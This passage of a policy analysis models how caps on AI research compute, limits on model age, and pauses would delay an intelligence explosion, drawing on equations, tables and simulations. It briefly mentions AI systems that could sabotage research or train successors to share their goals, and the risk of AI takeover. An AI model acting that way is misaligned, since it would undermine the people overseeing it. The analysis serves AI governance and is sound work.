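| 0.7 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 | 25 |

The choice of exponent changes the delay factor about twofold under a mild cap and more than tenfold under a severe one.

The cap a regulator would need to achieve a particular delay depends on the exponent, which is uncertain. To double the time AI takes to reach a given level of efficiency, a cap would have to reduce the research share to 61% of its previous value if the exponent is 1.4, to 37% if it is 0.7, and to 10% if it is 0.3. A cap chosen for an exponent of 1.4 would multiply that time by only 1.16 if the exponent were 0.3.

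λ also affects how quickly an explosion builds up, even though it does not decide whether one happens. In Forethought's model with r at 2.5 and an exponent of 0.3, software has to double between five and six times before the pace of progress doubles. In Chan and colleagues' example, with a lower r of 1.39 but λ at 1.40, the pace doubles after fewer than three doublings.

### The 17-month example with other values

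In Chan and colleagues' example, nine doublings of efficiency take about 17 months. If λ were 0.7 instead of 1.40 and r stayed at 1.39, each doubling would take 87% as long as the previous one instead of 76%, and the nine doublings would take about 25 months.

With half the research share, every doubling takes 1.6 times as long, and the total becomes about 41 months. The cap now adds 16 months instead of 28.

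The forecast without a cap also changes. After nine doublings, progress is 3.4 times as fast as at the start instead of ten times. A tenfold increase in pace would take 17 doublings and about 32 months. Chan and colleagues' estimate of about 1.5 years therefore depends on a high λ as well as r above 1.

If r is below 1, progress slows over time. With r at 0.83, the value for chess programs, and λ still at 0.7, each doubling takes 11% longer than the one before, so the ninth takes about ten months. All nine take 63 months at the full share and 103 at half. The cap multiplies the time by the same 1.6, but it adds 40 months because the uncapped time is longer.

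The next table repeats the calculation for other combinations. Each cell shows the time for nine doublings in months; the first number is for the full share and the second is for half the share. The value 1.89 is the estimate for language models.

| r | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 49 / 60 | 63 / 103 | 106 / 279 |
| 1 | 41 / 50 | 41 / 66 | 41 / 107 |
| 1.39 | 32 / 40 | 25 / 41 | 17 / 45 |
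| 1.89 | 28 / 35 | 19 / 31 | 12 / 32 |

In the row for r = 1.39, the times at half the share are 40, 41 and 45 months, while the times at the full share range from 17 to 32. A high λ makes uncapped progress accelerate faster, but it also makes the cap slow progress more, and with a halved share the two effects nearly cancel. A forecaster who trusted the estimate of r but did not know λ could predict the capped company's progress fairly well, but not how much of that time the cap had added.

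In every column, the cap adds more months as r falls. At λ = 0.7, it adds 12 months if r is 1.89 and 40 months if r is 0.83. A cap therefore adds the most time when research does not speed itself up, which is when a regulator worried about an explosion needs the delay least. It would also postpone the benefits of AI the longest in that case.

All the entries in the table assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If full automation immediately made research several times faster, all the times in the table would shrink in proportion, including the months the cap adds. Even a company with r below 1 could then go through several doublings quickly.

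### Mistakes about output and mistakes about effort

Estimates of r and λ may be wrong for several reasons, which don't all affect a cap in the same way. If researchers mismeasure how fast efficiency has grown, they get r wrong but not λ. If efficiency has grown faster than they measured, the difficulty of finding improvements has risen more slowly than they estimated, so β is lower and r is higher. The delay factor stays the same because it depends only on λ.

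If researchers mismeasure how fast effort has grown, their estimates of r and λ will be wrong by the same proportion. For example, if the logarithm of effort really grew 25% faster than the records show, each unit of effort achieved less than it seemed to, and both estimates should be a fifth lower.

The most common problem with how output is measured is that nearly all estimates use training efficiency, while the size of an automated workforce depends on inference efficiency, meaning how much compute each AI researcher needs to run. Davidson and Houlden infer from research on the best model size for a given training budget that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four. If the factor is two, r should be half as large as estimated. Price data suggest larger gains in inference efficiency. Chan and colleagues cite data showing that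 the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of that.

Nobody knows whether the estimates of r are too high or too low on balance. The lower r is, the slower takeoff would be, and the more months a cap would add.

Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for AI agents. Including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software, so they had to assume constant progress, but they think progress may have sped up with models trained to reason at length. Some algorithms, such as transformers, work well only in large training runs. Part of the measured gain from these algorithms would not recur on a fixed stock of chips, so the historical r is too high for that situation. None of these errors changes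 the proportion by which a cap slows progress.

Growth in compute alongside software is a more serious problem because it also distorts the measure of research effort. If the number of experiments grew along with staff, an estimate based on staff alone attributes the chips' contribution to people. Both r and λ are then too high for a company that adds only AI researchers, and a cap on those researchers would slow progress less than the estimates imply.

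The error can be large. If λ is 0.7 and r is 1.39 for all research inputs together, and compute has two-thirds of the weight, then the exponent on AI labor falls to 0.23 and r to 0.46. In the example, nine doublings would then take about 97 months on a fixed number of chips. Halving the number of AI researchers would raise this to 113 months, a delay factor of only 1.2. A cap that also halved experiments would raise it to 157 months, because the full exponent of 0.7 applies when both inputs fall together.

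Counts of published research are a poor measure of labor. Ho and Whitfill counted papers, and Chan and colleagues describe a method that counts authors, but many researchers who train models publish nothing. Some discoveries also come from outside the field being counted. For example, language models depend on residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network, an idea that owes much to computer vision.

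Ho and Whitfill think that counting research outside AI companies might raise their estimates, since academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the companies'. If total effort grew 20% more slowly than measured effort, r would rise from 1.39 to 1.73 and λ from 0.7 to 0.88. Halving the research share would then multiply the time by 1.8 instead of 1.6, so a cap would have more effect than the current estimates imply. Counting a neighboring field that grew faster than the measured one would have the opposite effect.

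Reverse causation would also mean that a cap has less effect than the estimates imply. If companies hire more researchers when progress is already going well, extra researchers look more productive than they are, and the estimate of λ is too high. The best-documented case, computer chess, has this weakness.

Finally, the whole equation has described growth well only when growth was slow. Chan and colleagues point out that economists tested it on industries that grew by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could involve rates many times higher.

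### A ceiling on parallel work

The power law assumes that a given percentage increase in researchers always speeds up research by the same percentage, however many researchers there already are. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot hold for very large numbers of researchers.

A company that builds a second identical factory can make twice as many goods, but a second team that repeats the first team's research produces almost nothing of value. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different tasks, run them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several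 rounds.

Two kinds of work in AI research are hard to divide. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run shorter. A million AI researchers also have to avoid repeating each other, learn from one another's results and agree on what to do next. Trammell calls the methods for doing this *parallelization technology*. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example.

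At any given time, these methods set a ceiling on how much research effort a company can use. The number of researchers limits progress, as in the usual equation, until their effort reaches the ceiling. Beyond that point, adding researchers doesn't speed up progress.

If a company has more AI researchers than it can use at once, a cap slows its research only if the cap cuts the workforce below that ceiling. Suppose a company runs the equivalent of a million researchers but can use only 300,000 at once. Halving the workforce would not slow its research. Cutting the workforce to a tenth would leave 100,000 researchers, a third of the number it could use. At λ = 0.7, the same progress would then take 2.2 times as long, compared with five times as long if there were no ceiling.

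Trammell believes that the number of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Estimates of λ from historical data therefore give little information about the ceiling, and they could greatly overstate a cap's effect on a company with millions of AI researchers. A cap strict enough to bring the company below the ceiling would still work, so the ceiling weakens mild caps the most.

The course of a whole takeoff depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth of the AI workforce, the usual results and the delay factor still hold. If it improves faster than AI technology in general but more slowly than the workforce grows, an explosion still occurs, but later than the usual equation predicts. In that case, the workforce would eventually outgrow the ceiling even under a constant cap. From then on, the capped company would advance as fast as an uncapped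 one at the same level of technology, and the delay would stop growing.

In Trammell's third case, the technology improves just fast enough to support steady exponential growth. Automating research would then raise the growth rate without making it climb forever, even if r were above 1. A high r is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips in this model.

The ceiling for AI researchers is unknown. New copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge, need no years of training and can read each other's code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects a large one-time rise when machines replace people. But copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

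Companies could raise the ceiling by training AI systems to think differently from one another, and could make each researcher better at choosing what to work on. A cap on the share of AI labor used for AI research would slow the development of such systems but would not prevent a company from using them once it had them.

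## Limits on a share, on an amount and on the age of models

The delay factors so far apply to a cap that keeps the research share constant. A regulator could instead fix the amount of compute that runs AI researchers, fix the amount of AI labor they supply, or let only older models do research. With the values from the 17-month example, nine doublings of algorithmic efficiency can take from eight months to 200 years, depending on which limit the regulator sets.

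### Four limits in one equation

The table applies each limit to the basic equation, with λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and AI systems doing all the research. The first three limits freeze the share, the compute or the labor at its starting level. The last allows only models at least nine months old, as AI Futures proposed in August 2026. In the right-hand column, the company's total compute doubles every six months, the pace assumed in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which models how companies divide compute under rules that slow them down. The times are derived from the basic equation and are not forecasts.

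| Limit | AI labor allowed | Nine doublings, total compute fixed | Nine doublings, total compute growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | A fixed fraction of all AI labor | 17 months | 8 months |
| Fixed compute for AI labor | Grows only with A | 17 months | 17 months |
| Fixed AI labor | Never grows | 200 years | 200 years |
| Models at least nine months old | Grows with A as it was nine months ago | 60 months | 25 months |

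### Share or amount of compute

A constant share and a fixed amount of compute have the same effect as long as the company buys no chips. Both then give the 17-month path of the earlier example.

A limit on the share and a limit on the amount have different effects once total compute grows. Under a 5% share limit, a company that doubles its chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but under a fixed limit on the amount, it can use the new chips only for other work.

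Gan gives exact dates for a constant share with growing compute. In the notation of the basic equation, with compute growing at the continuous rate g, a company that would reach some level of efficiency at date t₀ under the share s₀ reaches it under the smaller share s₁ at:

t₁ = ln[1 + (s₀/s₁)^λ × (e^(λgt₀) − 1)] / (λg)

The cap still multiplies the research needed by (s₀/s₁)^λ, but that research gets done faster and faster as compute grows. In the example, halving the share moves the ninth doubling from month 8 to month 13, whereas the same cut added 28 months with fixed chips. Cutting the share to a tenth moves the ninth doubling to about month 26, compared with 36 years with fixed chips.

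Under the formula, the delay can never exceed the time compute takes to grow by the same factor as the share fell, which is six months for a halving and 20 months for a tenfold cut. The delay also depends much less on λ than it does when the number of chips is fixed. If λ were 0.7 and r stayed at 1.39, halving the share would add about four months instead of five.

These delays are short because compute doubles quickly in the example. If it doubled every 18 months, as Davidson's 2023 estimates imply for the world's total compute, halving the share would add about 11 months.

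A share limit also gives the company a reason to buy chips. Gan compares it to environmental rules that limit pollution per unit of output, which can lead firms to produce more. Customers would help pay for the expansion, through the economic feedback loop that Davidson and colleagues describe. A fixed limit on the amount of compute would prevent the company from increasing its AI research labor this way, though it could still spend its revenue on human researchers and, if the rule allowed, on experiments.

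To keep C constant in the equation, a regulator who fixed the amount would have to count it in operations. A limit counted in chips would loosen whenever manufacturers made faster chips.

### A fixed amount of AI labor

If a regulator fixed the amount of AI labor itself, the company would have to take chips away from research every time its algorithms improved. The growth rate becomes:

growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β)

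L is now a constant, so better algorithms no longer increase the amount of research and only make the next improvement harder to find. Each doubling takes about 2.01 (2^1.01) times as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 9, the third 18, and all nine take about 2,400 months, or 200 years. Ord notes that, more generally, Jones's equation doesn't allow even exponential growth if the workforce stays constant.

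The 200-year estimate depends entirely on β, which economists have not been able to measure separately from λ. If λ were 0.7 and β 0.505, r would be the same, but each doubling would take 1.42 times as long as the last, and nine doublings would take about 20 years. The equation also leaves out people and experiments, whose growth would shorten both estimates.

This limit would be the hardest of the four to enforce. By the ninth doubling, the company could use only 1/512 of the compute it started with, and an auditor would need a reliable way to estimate how many ordinary AI researchers a better one equals.

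### Only older models

Under an age limit, the AI researchers are as efficient as the company's models were τ (tau) months ago:

L = s C A(t−τ)

Gan represents the rule in the same way, by letting the speed of research depend on the model of some months earlier.

The immediate effect of the age limit depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. If efficiency has been doubling every 4.5 months, nine-month-old models are a quarter as efficient as new ones. The same chips then supply a quarter of the labor, and at λ = 1.40 research slows to a seventh of its speed. If efficiency had been doubling every six weeks, nine-month-old models would supply only 1/64 of the labor. The limit therefore tightens automatically as progress speeds up. AI Futures counts this as an advantage because the rule would slow research most in a fast takeoff and little in a slow one.

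An age limit also rules out the infinite efficiency that the basic equation otherwise predicts at a definite date. Substituting the new L into the equation and collecting the current A on the left gives:

d(A^β)/dt = β δ (sC)^λ A(t−τ)^λ

For the first τ months, the right-hand side of the equation depends only on models that already exist, so A can rise only by a finite amount. For the next τ months, the right-hand side depends on models from the first period, when A was finite, so the rise is again finite. The same argument applies to each later period, so A is finite at every date, whatever the values of λ and β.

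Progress can still accelerate. When A grows quickly, the most recent part of each period contributes most of the gain, so A^β ends up roughly proportional to what A^λ was τ months earlier. Taking logarithms, ln A is then roughly λ/β, or r, times its value τ months earlier, and the remaining terms become negligible as ln A grows. If r is above 1, the long-run result is:

growth rate of ln A = ln(r) / τ

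With r = 1.39 and τ = 9 months, this is about 3.6% a month. The number of doublings completed so far would double about every 19 months.

This rate doesn't depend on the share or the number of chips, which affect how soon the company reaches it. In the long run, r and the age limit determine how strongly progress accelerates. If r is below 1, growth keeps slowing, nine-month-old models become nearly as good as new ones, and the age limit eventually makes little difference.

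The 60 months in the table come from solving this equation numerically, assuming that efficiency had doubled every 4.5 months before the limit began. Efficiency doubles 1.6 times in the first 18 months, 4.1 times by month 36 and 7.6 times by month 54. The company needs about 45 months to reach the pace at which it would have started without the limit.

### Generation time

Ord explains why such a delay matters. He uses the term *generation time* for the length of one round of the feedback loop, from one AI system's research to the better system that does the next round. Efficiency can become infinite by some date only if the company completes infinitely many rounds before then, which requires the generation time to shrink toward zero fast enough. Rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years, but the total for rounds of one year, half a year, a third of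 a year and so on grows without limit.

The size of the gain in each round matters much less. Ord's example is an equation in which progress is proportional to A². If the feedback is continuous, A becomes infinite at a definite date. With rounds of fixed length, A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but finite at every date. Growth under an age limit is also an exponential of an exponential when r is above 1. The time efficiency takes to double can shrink toward zero whether or not growth becomes infinite, so a falling doubling time does not show that efficiency will become infinite.

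An age limit effectively sets a legal minimum for the generation time. Ord doesn't discuss this rule, but he suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

Even without a rule, training takes time, about three months for a leading model in 2025. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares simple spreadsheet models with and without retraining. When the first training run takes 100 days, retraining extends the time until efficiency becomes infinite from about five months to about 16. That time remains finite because better algorithms shorten the training runs, but they couldn't shorten a nine-month rule.

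The company could, however, improve how it uses its old models. Forethought lists gains that don't require training a new model from scratch, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model. Suppose a fraction φ (phi) of each percentage gain in A reaches old models immediately. The basic equation then gives an explosion in finite time whenever φ × r exceeds 1, which at r = 1.39 would require φ to be above 72%. A rule about training dates would therefore probably prevent such an explosion even if companies kept improving the software around old models, but it would slow the companies less than the table suggests.

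### Holding the pace constant

None of the four limits keeps progress at a steady pace. The growth rate under full automation, δ (sC)^λ A^(λ−β), stays constant only if (sC)^λ falls exactly as fast as A^(λ−β) rises. Taking the λ-th root of both gives the share that holds the pace constant:

s is proportional to A^−(1−1/r) / C

The share has to fall as algorithms improve, and also in proportion to any growth in total compute. In the 17-month example, the exponent on A is −0.28, so the share falls 5.7-fold over nine doublings if total compute stays fixed. Each doubling then takes 4.5 months, and all nine take about 40 months.

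After those 40 months, a company whose compute doubled every six months would have 108 times as many operations to use. The table shows how far the share would have to fall in each case, for several values of r. Forethought's median estimate of r is 1.2.

| r | Change in the share over nine doublings, total compute fixed | Total compute doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Rises 3.6-fold | Falls 30-fold |
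| 1 | No change | Falls 108-fold |
| 1.2 | Falls 2.8-fold | Falls 300-fold |
| 1.39 | Falls 5.7-fold | Falls 610-fold |
| 1.89 | Falls 19-fold | Falls 2,000-fold |

If r were 1.39, a company that started with a research share of 20% would end at 3.5% if its chips stayed fixed, but at 0.03% if its compute kept doubling. Such small shares would be hard to audit. A limit on the amount of compute would be a more practical way to hold the pace, because it would require only the cuts in the middle column.

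Even under these cuts, AI labor used for research keeps growing. At r = 1.39 and a constant pace, it rises 90-fold over nine doublings, just enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. This case lies between a constant share of fixed chips, under which AI labor rises 512-fold, and a fixed amount of AI labor.

The exponent contains r but not λ, so a regulator who wanted a constant pace would not need to know how much a given cut slows research. Knowing r in advance would help, but the regulator could instead measure progress and lower the limit whenever progress sped up, much as AI Futures proposes adjusting its compute minimums. The regulator could respond late, however, because the ninth doubling in the example without a limit takes only about two weeks.

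The formula also assumes that AI does all the research. If AI does a constant fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest, f × r replaces r in the Cobb-Douglas version, and the share of AI labor used for AI research needs to fall less. At f = 0.8 and r = 1.39, the share would fall 1.9-fold over nine doublings of A with fixed chips. If f rose toward 1, the regulator would have to cut the share further to offset the growing contribution of AI labor.

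### When a limit ends

A limit on research doesn't stop a company from buying chips or, in most cases, from improving its algorithms. When the limit ends, the company can immediately use the new chips and better algorithms.

Suppose total compute doubles every six months and a regulator lifts the limit after a year, when the company has four times as many chips. If the limit fixed the amount of compute for research and the company returns to its original research share, AI labor for research jumps fourfold. If the limit fixed the amount of AI labor instead, the jump is about 15-fold, because the company can now also use algorithms that have become 3.7 times as efficient. After a nine-month age limit, the jump is more than fourfold, because the company also replaces its old models with much better ones. After a cap at half the original share, AI labor for research doubles, because the company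 was already using some of the new chips for research.

If a company pauses all capability research, it makes up part of the delay after it resumes. Without a pause, the company in the example completes its nine doublings in eight months. If it stops all capability research for a year and then resumes at its original share, it completes them within two months of resuming. The pause therefore delays the ninth doubling by only about six months, and the company passes through all nine levels four times as fast. With λ at 0.7 and r at 1.39, it would pass through them in seven months instead of 14.

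People who work on AI policy call such accumulated, unused capacity an *overhang*. According to Gan, AI Futures warns that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists an overhang as one way a pause can backfire.

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%, even if safety research achieves nothing. Gan's model separates the danger of using an AI system of a given capability, which adds up each month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability rises. A company that pauses early waits with a relatively safe system and then passes quickly through the most dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the probability of catastrophe, because the company waits with a more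 dangerous system.

This result assumes that the danger of each step doesn't increase with speed. If a company that goes through nine doublings in two months makes more serious mistakes than one that takes eight months, the harm from the fast catch-up could outweigh the benefit of the pause. The 75% is a judgment from AI Futures' worked example, not an estimate based on data.

A regulator could avoid the jump by lifting the limit only partly. In Gan's scenario, a company normally uses half of its compute for capability research. After a year's delay its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow its original path one year late with an eighth of its compute, which frees three-eighths for safety research or customers. In the basic equation too, a company that resumed at a quarter of its old share would take eight months to complete the nine doublings, the same as without the pause. The partial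 limit would have to stay in force until the company had reached the levels the regulator was worried about.

### When one side breaks an agreement

A country or company that secretly breaks an agreement escapes its limit and also benefits from accumulated compute. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed research. Most of its early progress would come from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source would run out as the gap closes.

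While both countries respect the pause, the gap in capability stays the same but the follower's compute keeps growing. If the follower broke the pause after 12 months, it could catch up in 8.6 months. If it broke the pause after 24 months, it could catch up in 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to detect a violation and respond.

Gan then asks how long the agreement remains worth keeping. As the catch-up time falls, inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more. Each country will pay only up to what it gains from the agreement. With the model's illustrative payoffs, the agreement holds through about month 19 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 32. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would hold only until month 11.

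Gan has no evidence for how much each country values survival and strategic control, so the dates are examples. Growing compute alone shortens the catch-up time, whatever those values are. A pause that also limited the number of chips would make it shorten more slowly.

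## Simulated limits on compute for AI research

AI Futures has simulated limits on AI research in a model that treats coding, the choice of experiments and training as separate steps. The results mostly follow the pattern the basic equation predicts. Most of the delay from a fixed research share comes while AI is still relatively weak. A rough estimate from November 2026 is that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

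### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

The model grew out of *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario. That forecast divided takeoff into four milestones. It estimated how long people would need to get from each one to the next without AI's help or larger training runs, and how many times faster software would improve with AI's help at each milestone.

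| Milestone | Speed-up from AI | Time to the next milestone, people only | Median date if the first arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: as good as the best human coder, but faster and cheaper | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all AI research | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
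| Superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

The speed-up starts at 25 and grows tenfold over what would be 19 years of human research. If it grows by a constant percentage with each step of progress, the research would take less than four months, which is close to the gap between the two median dates. At a constant speed-up of 25, it would take about nine months. The inputs are mostly judgment, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the 19 years runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

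The forecast has no input for the research share, but it defines its first milestone using a share of compute. A company has a superhuman coder when 5% of its compute could run 30 AI coders per human researcher, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best human coder. If a law limited all capabilities research to 5% of compute, the company could run all of these coders only by giving up experiments and training. If it gave AI coders a tenth of that 5%, it could run three per researcher.

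### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced separate forecasts of when takeoff would start and how long it would last. In the model's first stage, AI automates coding. The stage ends with the *Automated Coder*, AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second stage, AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from their results. The third stage is the intelligence explosion, which ends in superintelligence.

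Effective compute drives the model, as it does Davidson's. The developers first used METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder would need. They extrapolated the trend to a task length that would amount to full automation, which Lifland put at about 130 years of human work. The fraction of coding tasks that AI can do reaches 100% at that point. Until then, a CES function combines the work of people and AI.

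Nobody knows which task length corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, based on company revenue and on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer uplift and extrapolate its excess over 1. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the excess is 0.5, so doubling the excess once brings the uplift to 2, and doubling it again brings the uplift to 3.

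The first version of the forecasts put full coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

### How the model divides compute

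The model has separate inputs for the compute used to run AI coders, for experiments and for training. Its developers set these based on assumptions about how AI companies behave. A reader commenting on the model asked why they didn't assume that companies divide compute optimally.

One of the developers replied that they had expected this to matter less than other inputs, and that "optimal" is hard to define. A company that wanted the best possible model at the end of the year should use all its chips for experiments until some date, then switch them all to training, but no real company works to a deadline like that. Solving for the best split would also make the equations more complex.

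The developer suggested checking how many extra experiment chips would make up for taking one chip away from the AI coders. At the best split between the two uses, the answer is one, and the developer guessed that the model would give a different number.

If a company starts with a poor split of compute, a simulated limit would look more effective than a real one. In the earlier example, research effort is the square root of the product of AI researchers and experiments, so a company that gives 10 units of compute to AI researchers and 90 to experiments has an effort of 30. Under a law that cuts the total to 30 units, effort falls to 9 if the company keeps its proportions, but only to 15 if it switches to an even split.

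### A floor of 70% for customers and 25% for safety

AI Futures proposed four kinds of limit in August 2026, ordered from the easiest to apply to the hardest:

1. A temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to spend all their compute on outside customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research.
3. A limit on which models companies may use for AI research.
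4. A maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would estimate.

For the second, the group simulated floors of 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety, starting when companies reach the Automated Coder. These floors leave 5% for capabilities. The group assumed that safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the simulated company does as much capabilities research as one with a 90% floor for customers and no floor for safety.

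The size of this cut depends on how companies already divide their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented but plausible example of a company's compute allocation with and without a 20% limit on capabilities. The columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Use of compute | No limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
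| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Without a limit, the company also trains its models on some of its work for customers. That work uses another 2% of compute, which brings the capabilities total to 66%.

The share falls 6.6-fold, from 66% to an effective 10%. With a fixed number of chips and λ at 0.7, the basic equation gives a delay factor of about 3.7. If compute doubles every six months, the delay can't exceed the time compute takes to grow 6.6-fold, which is about 16 months. Spillover from safety research doubles the effective share from 5% to 10%, which shortens the delay by at most six months compared with a strict 5% limit.

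Neither calculation includes training runs. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. At a company that gave 64% of its compute to capabilities, a tenth of that would be about 6% of all its compute, more than the proposal leaves for training, experiments and AI researchers combined. The company would have to train smaller models or take longer to train each one, so the limit would hold back capabilities even if research didn't slow down.

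### Where the extra time falls

AI Futures ran the simulation with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median inputs and published charts of the resulting paths. Its main conclusion is that most of the time gained by holding the share constant comes at relatively low levels of capability. The group considers this a serious weakness because it most wants extra time late in takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more of the safety research.

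The basic equation has the same weakness, as in the 17-month example. In the partial automation example, most of the delay came in the last stage, but the cap there applied only to AI labor. AI Futures' limit starts after AI has automated coding, and it also applies to experiments and training, which research needs at every stage.

In November, Larsen and Dean roughly estimated that capping AI research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In the basic equation, cutting the share from 66% to 15% delays progress by at most 13 months if compute doubles every six months. The two estimates agree partly by luck, since the equation assumes that AI does all the research and the 66% is an invented figure. Still, a much longer delay would need either a deeper cut or slower growth in the number of chips. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short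 to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something that lasts longer.

Compute taken from capabilities research could go to safety research instead of customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In the scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by less than one additional percentage point. If Gan is right, the 25% floor for safety matters more than the 5% ceiling on capabilities. But the calculation limits how far a regulator may delay any capability, which rules out the deepest cuts in research, and it depends on an assumption about how much safety research achieves.

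### Research by older models

The third kind of limit is the nine-month age rule. In AI Futures' simulation, progress at low capability is faster under this rule than under the compute floors, and progress at high capability is slower.

The basic equation with a lag gives the same ordering. The table compares the nine-month rule with a research share held constant at 41% of its original level, chosen so that both reach the ninth doubling at the same time. The two cases use λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a fixed number of chips.

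| Month | Doublings completed, nine-month rule | Doublings completed, constant share |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 36 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 54 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| 60 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

In the last six months, the company with a constant share completes 2.6 doublings and the company with older models completes 1.4. The rule therefore leaves people more time with the most capable systems.

The rule slows a fast takeoff most, as the lagged equation predicts, so people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development would expect it to slow progress only a little and might accept it. It also has two advantages that growth equations leave out. The public would get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, and the rule would delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

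The group recommended choosing either the floors or the age rule. Two of its members, elifland and romeo (2026), have since changed their minds. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, they judge caps about as good as age rules or slightly better. They think the best policy would combine the two, leaving aside whether governments would accept it. The cap would slow research at once, and the age rule would do more later.

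The timing differs because AI does only part of the research work today. The age rule would remove three-quarters of AI labor, but in the Cobb-Douglas version with λ = 1 and AI doing 26% of the work, as at Anthropic in August, that loss slows research by a factor of only 1.4. A cap on all research compute also cuts experiments, which human researchers need as much as AI systems do.

### When to start

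AI Futures also simulated different starting dates for the compute floors. An earlier start delays the Automated Coder and lengthens the takeoff after it, but by less time than the delay.

Growth in compute can explain this in the basic equation. With λ at 0.7, a cut from 66% to 15% slows research by a factor of 2.8. If the cap has already delayed the Automated Coder by a year and compute doubles every six months, the company has four times as much compute when takeoff begins, which makes research 2.6 times as fast. Takeoff then starts at about 94% of the pace it would have had with no cap, compared with 36% if the same cap began only at the Automated Coder.

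A limit in only one country can't last indefinitely. AI Futures puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying them. Starting the limit early could use up that year before the dangerous stage. But American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so going fast at first might just give China better models to steal. A plan to impose the limit later might also fail, because a government could change its mind, or companies could pass the Automated Coder milestone before people agreed that they had reached it.

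The group was confident that strict limits should apply from roughly the Automated Coder onward. In August its members disagreed about whether to impose them immediately, but they all supported a moderate trial, such as a 5–20% floor for safety research.

### Evading the limits and checking them

If a company had to reserve a minimum share of its compute for customers, it could get around the rule by making research look like customer work. It could pay another firm to generate training data with the company's models and then buy the data, or it could train on records of what its customers did. AI Futures would forbid both. A company could also stockpile training data before a complete pause, and could still improve the efficiency of its models by hand during the pause.

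AI Futures would start the minimum share of compute for safety research at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities. The minimum would rise toward 25% once the arrangement was producing safety research without much progress in capabilities. The arrangement depends on companies publishing their safety research, but if they had to publish everything, they might avoid using their best algorithms in safety experiments, which would make the work less relevant to real systems. Companies could therefore keep some code secret with an auditor's approval.

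To enforce an age rule, auditors would have to review what an AI model had been doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. They would also have to know about all the company's chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on research requires an account of compute use, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody monitors.

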